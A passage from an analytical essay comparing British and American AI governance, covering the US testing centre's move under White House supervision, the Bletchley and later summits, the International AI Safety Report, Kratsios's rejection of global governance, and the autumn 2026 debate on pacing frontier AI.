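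In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report citing unnamed sources. But that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that more research from the centre would help American developers (Budd, 2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing the reviews.

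On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISSI officials had been told to report informally to an office of the White House. The previous month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to both Kratsios and Cairncross. That account helps to identify the office, though it implies two that share the supervision, Kratsios's OSTP and Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

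According to the same story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months before, in about April. If Kratsios accepted straight away, he was helping to run it when the order to stop publishing came in June. If he didn't, the decision may have had nothing to do with him. The reports don't show whether he accepted straight away, or that he asked for the pause or changed a finding.

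Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The second view is plausible because the centre had such a small budget and no permanent director that it had little to lose from a powerful patron. But the centre could gain this support and still publish its findings under White House supervision. Outsiders could then check whether the findings had become less critical.

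Kratsios's position is also weaker than the arrangement suggests. He was not among the four people Trump named in October to lead what Trump calls his Super Intelligence Force, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. One of the four, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the administration's AI czar. Kratsios may have more influence on the science, because he and Sacks co-chair the council from which Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks.

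### Light rules and their critics

Vallance and Kratsios work in different systems, but the case for their approach to rules is similar. Vallance wrote that Britain had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build a foundational AI company, and that acting too early was riskier than acting too late. A premature rule can focus attention on the wrong danger and drive companies abroad. Executive Order 14409 makes much the same point in harsher language, referring to regulation that would "stifle" innovation.

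Vallance acknowledged that both of his claims came from industry. The claims could still be true, but companies that would have to obey a rule are poor judges of whether it is too early. He also advised regulators to build up their knowledge quickly so that they could act "at the right time". He did not say how anyone would recognise that time and, as McLean told peers later that year, Britain had no warning signs for an AI catastrophe.

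Regulating by sector has another problem. A medical regulator can judge an AI tool that reads scans because it understands the harm a missed tumour can do. But it has no reason to ask whether the underlying model can also break into a power company's computers, and the power company's regulator may never see the model. Supporters of light rules can reply that government testers fill this gap without requiring a licence, and five leading developers have made agreements with the American centre.

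That works as long as the developers cooperate. The Congressional Research Service points to gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that the order still let companies release powerful models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the centre's duties are not set out in law, so a new president could drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

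Within two weeks of signing an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of the company's Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the effect as a licensing regime that could spread to other developers. A reluctant company therefore has reason to fear intervention, but it can't read the framework in advance or know what would trigger the next action. Vallance had hoped that a lighter approach would give businesses clarity, which he saw as one of its main benefits.

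## What the advisers did at summits and in international bodies

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. McLean's part of government had spent much of the summer preparing for it, and her office wrote the annex on future risks. Later in November, she told the Communications and Digital Committee that a summit panel on what scientists should do had called for repeatable experiments, which she also wanted. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to the summit.

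Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, described its results to MPs six days after it ended, in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first shared statement of what frontier AI is and the risks it poses. Clifford said the text had to stay fairly general. Open-source models were among the hardest subjects to agree on.

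In a narrower agreement, also made at the summit, nine leading developers agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Clifford argued against leaving this to the companies because they don't have the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that some tests require, and because competition would push them to cut testing short. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but it had no serious rival at the time.

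The G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia were part of this agreement, but China was not. Clifford denied that there had been a quarrel. He said Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so the two sides had little to test together. That reason no longer holds, because people all over the world can now download Chinese models such as GLM and DeepSeek.

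### The International AI Safety Report

Ministers at Bletchley also commissioned a report on the state of the science, now called the International AI Safety Report. Clifford said the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the AI report. About 100 experts contribute to it, and Britain's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat for the first edition, according to a letter to MPs from the technology secretary, Kyle (2025).

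Governments take part in the *International AI Safety Report* through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026). The panel comments on the science, but the experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. In the IPCC's climate reports, on which it is modelled, governments approve the main summary line by line. The AI report does not recommend policies.

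McLean agreed to sit on the panel for Britain. She told peers that she would advise on the report, not write it, and that she was trying to "chivvy my mates", the chief scientific advisers of other countries, to join as well. Three weeks earlier, however, Clifford had told MPs that he expected the nominees to come from outside government and to be mostly academics. An official like McLean can take the findings straight to a prime minister, but having more officials on the panel makes it more important that they can't overrule the writers.

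An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Shorter updates appeared between the full editions, including one on technical safeguards in November 2025, which repeats that the panel endorses no particular policy (Bengio, 2025). The second full edition, published in February 2026, concluded that AI had improved faster than many experts expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that ways of managing those risks were getting better but were still not good enough.

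The United States supported the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed. This probably changed little in the text, since governments neither write nor approve it, but the report lost the endorsement of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

### From Paris to New Delhi

When the Paris summit met on 10 and 11 February 2025, Trump was president again and the Senate had not yet confirmed Kratsios. Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States and tried to move the discussion from safety to opportunity. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

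Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control". According to the United Nations transcript, he also listed "so-called existential risk" among "ideological fixations", alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism". Earlier in the meeting, Bengio had warned that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would not harm people, and had listed loss of human control and help with biological weapons among the risks, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

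In the same speech, he did warn that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen systems of political control. Earlier that week, Trump had promised an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, as Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* reported. The administration was therefore willing to cooperate on at least one catastrophic danger, provided it led the effort.

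China's representative wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI. Russia's representative wanted it to play a coordinating role, and objected that Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had been restricted meetings that could not represent everyone. That is a fair criticism of Britain's approach, since most countries were not at Bletchley. But the testing deal would have been much harder to reach in a body of 193 members than in a smaller meeting.

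Kratsios led the American delegation to the next summit, in New Delhi, and spoke on its last day, 20 February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in the speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He was pleased that the summits' focus had moved from safety to action and then impact, though he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear".

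### Exporting the American stack

Kratsios's alternative to negotiated rules is to have other countries use American technology. At CSIS in July 2025 he traced the idea to Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their telephone networks. Many refused, even though he thought the Western equipment was better. Huawei sold a complete system with financing, while American and allied companies sold parts.

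He thought the stakes were higher with AI because governments would feed tax and health records into whatever models they bought. Under the export programme, the Commerce Department works with companies to assemble packages, known as the "stack", of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Federal lenders accustomed to financing ports and aircraft help foreign buyers pay.

In New Delhi he added several schemes to this. One brings partner countries' own technology companies into the American stack. Another, the Tech Prosperity Corps, is a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers to help countries use AI in public services. A third is an initiative for industry to develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

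Kratsios has described the programme's purpose in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In July 2025 he wanted to "make the entire world run on our American AI stack", and said that exports would help countries speak the same language when they regulate AI, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*. In New Delhi he said that the United States preferred working with local technology to "imposing global standards" or locking customers in. If the programme succeeds, American companies will in practice set many of the world's technical standards, and buyers will have much less say in them than they would in a negotiation.

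It is also unclear how much the exports would spread safety practices. Kratsios wanted NIST, the American standards agency, to develop measurements so that everyone evaluates models in the same way. Foreign buyers could adopt these, but buying a data centre doesn't oblige them to test the models they run there.

### The debate on pacing in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Kratsios co-hosted a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, where the United States urged the other members not to write new rules for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). Later that month the heads of two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most capable models. They made their case to the Security Council on 23 September.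 Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing. Altman also wanted international standards, along with fast reporting of incidents.

Kratsios, answering for the United States, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. The day before, Trump had called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

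ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies released new models in the week after their first calls to pace AI development. These releases make their promises to slow down on their own less convincing, but support their request to governments, since a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that the developers were right and that governments could not leave the problem to them. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and he promised to use the position to seek a single set of global standards. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN. But China's ambassador told the council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and promoted open-source models, which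 are the hardest kind for any agreement to control.

### The argument that no country can protect itself alone

McLean shared Vallance's view that countries need an international position on AI. "We cannot do this on our own," she told peers in November 2023. Britain could regulate until it was blue in the face, she said, "but what happens then?" Neither of them set out the reasoning in full, but it seems to be this:

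1. Someone can use a model built in one country to harm people in another.
2. A government can enforce its rules only on the developers and users it has power over.
3. Strict rules at home therefore still leave a country exposed to models built under weaker rules elsewhere.
4. The country can't remove this exposure by itself.
5. So it needs a shared position with other countries.

The fourth step is true, but a country can reduce its exposure a good deal without anyone's agreement by repairing its software, stockpiling vaccines and giving its hospitals working backups. David Lammy, speaking for Britain at the Security Council in 2025, called resilience the only way forward.

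A more serious difficulty is that a shared position does little if the countries that matter most stay out. The United States has most of the leading developers and rejects global governance. An agreement without it would mainly bind countries that have few frontier models. Any country that did restrain its developers might also fall behind, as Vallance said when discussing a British pause.

His defenders can reply that a shared position doesn't have to limit development. Countries can agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, or on how to warn each other about incidents, without giving up much to their competitors, and this is useful even if some countries, including the United States, stay out. The case for common limits mostly fails without the United States, because a single dangerous open model released anywhere would be available everywhere.

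### The argument against global governance

Kratsios's speeches at the UN and in New Delhi contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Countries have different needs, so each should govern AI for its own people.
2. International control would move those decisions to bureaucracies that the people affected don't control.
3. These bureaucracies concentrate on speculative risks, so their rules would slow useful technology and protect companies that are already large.
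4. Developing countries would suffer most, because they are already behind in adopting AI.
5. Centralised control would also make it easier to use AI for tyranny.
6. Countries should therefore reject global governance and adopt the best technology available under their own laws.

The first step works well for AI in schools or tax offices, where the effects stay mostly within one country, but badly for a cyberattack or an engineered virus, which a country's own laws can't keep out. The second step overstates what the UN was doing when Kratsios first attacked it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, answered in 2025 that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The Global Dialogue is a place to talk, and Bengio's report makes no recommendations.

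Kratsios could reply that talks and expert reports make it easier to adopt binding rules later. Miliband's plan for a single set of global standards makes that fear more reasonable than it was in 2025. The administration also worries about Chinese influence in international bodies. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios responded by trying to shrink the role of these bodies, when the United States could have tried to lead them. If other countries keep using them without the United States, China will have more influence. Axios (2025) also warned that the United States may be outside any agreement on how to handle an AI disaster when one happens.

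Buying American AI also gives a country less sovereignty than Kratsios suggests. When export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, a foreign ministry that had built its services on them could have done nothing about it. Kratsios answers that buyers can own their data centres and adapt American open-source models, which nobody can withdraw. This works where those models are strong enough, but the two open models that AISI found to be only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks are both Chinese.

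In practice the administration accepts some cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that it saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and was still talking to allies about certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). So it agrees with McLean that some dangers cross borders, but disagrees about which AI dangers are real enough to justify joint action and whether anyone should have authority over American developers.

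In New Delhi, Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades out of fear. In September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, drew the opposite conclusion from nuclear power, arguing that countries must regulate AI together. The history fits Barrot's case better. Nuclear power slowed mainly because of costs, public opposition and national regulators. International inspectors checked that civilian reactors were not supplying weapons programmes, and left the decision to build reactors to each country.
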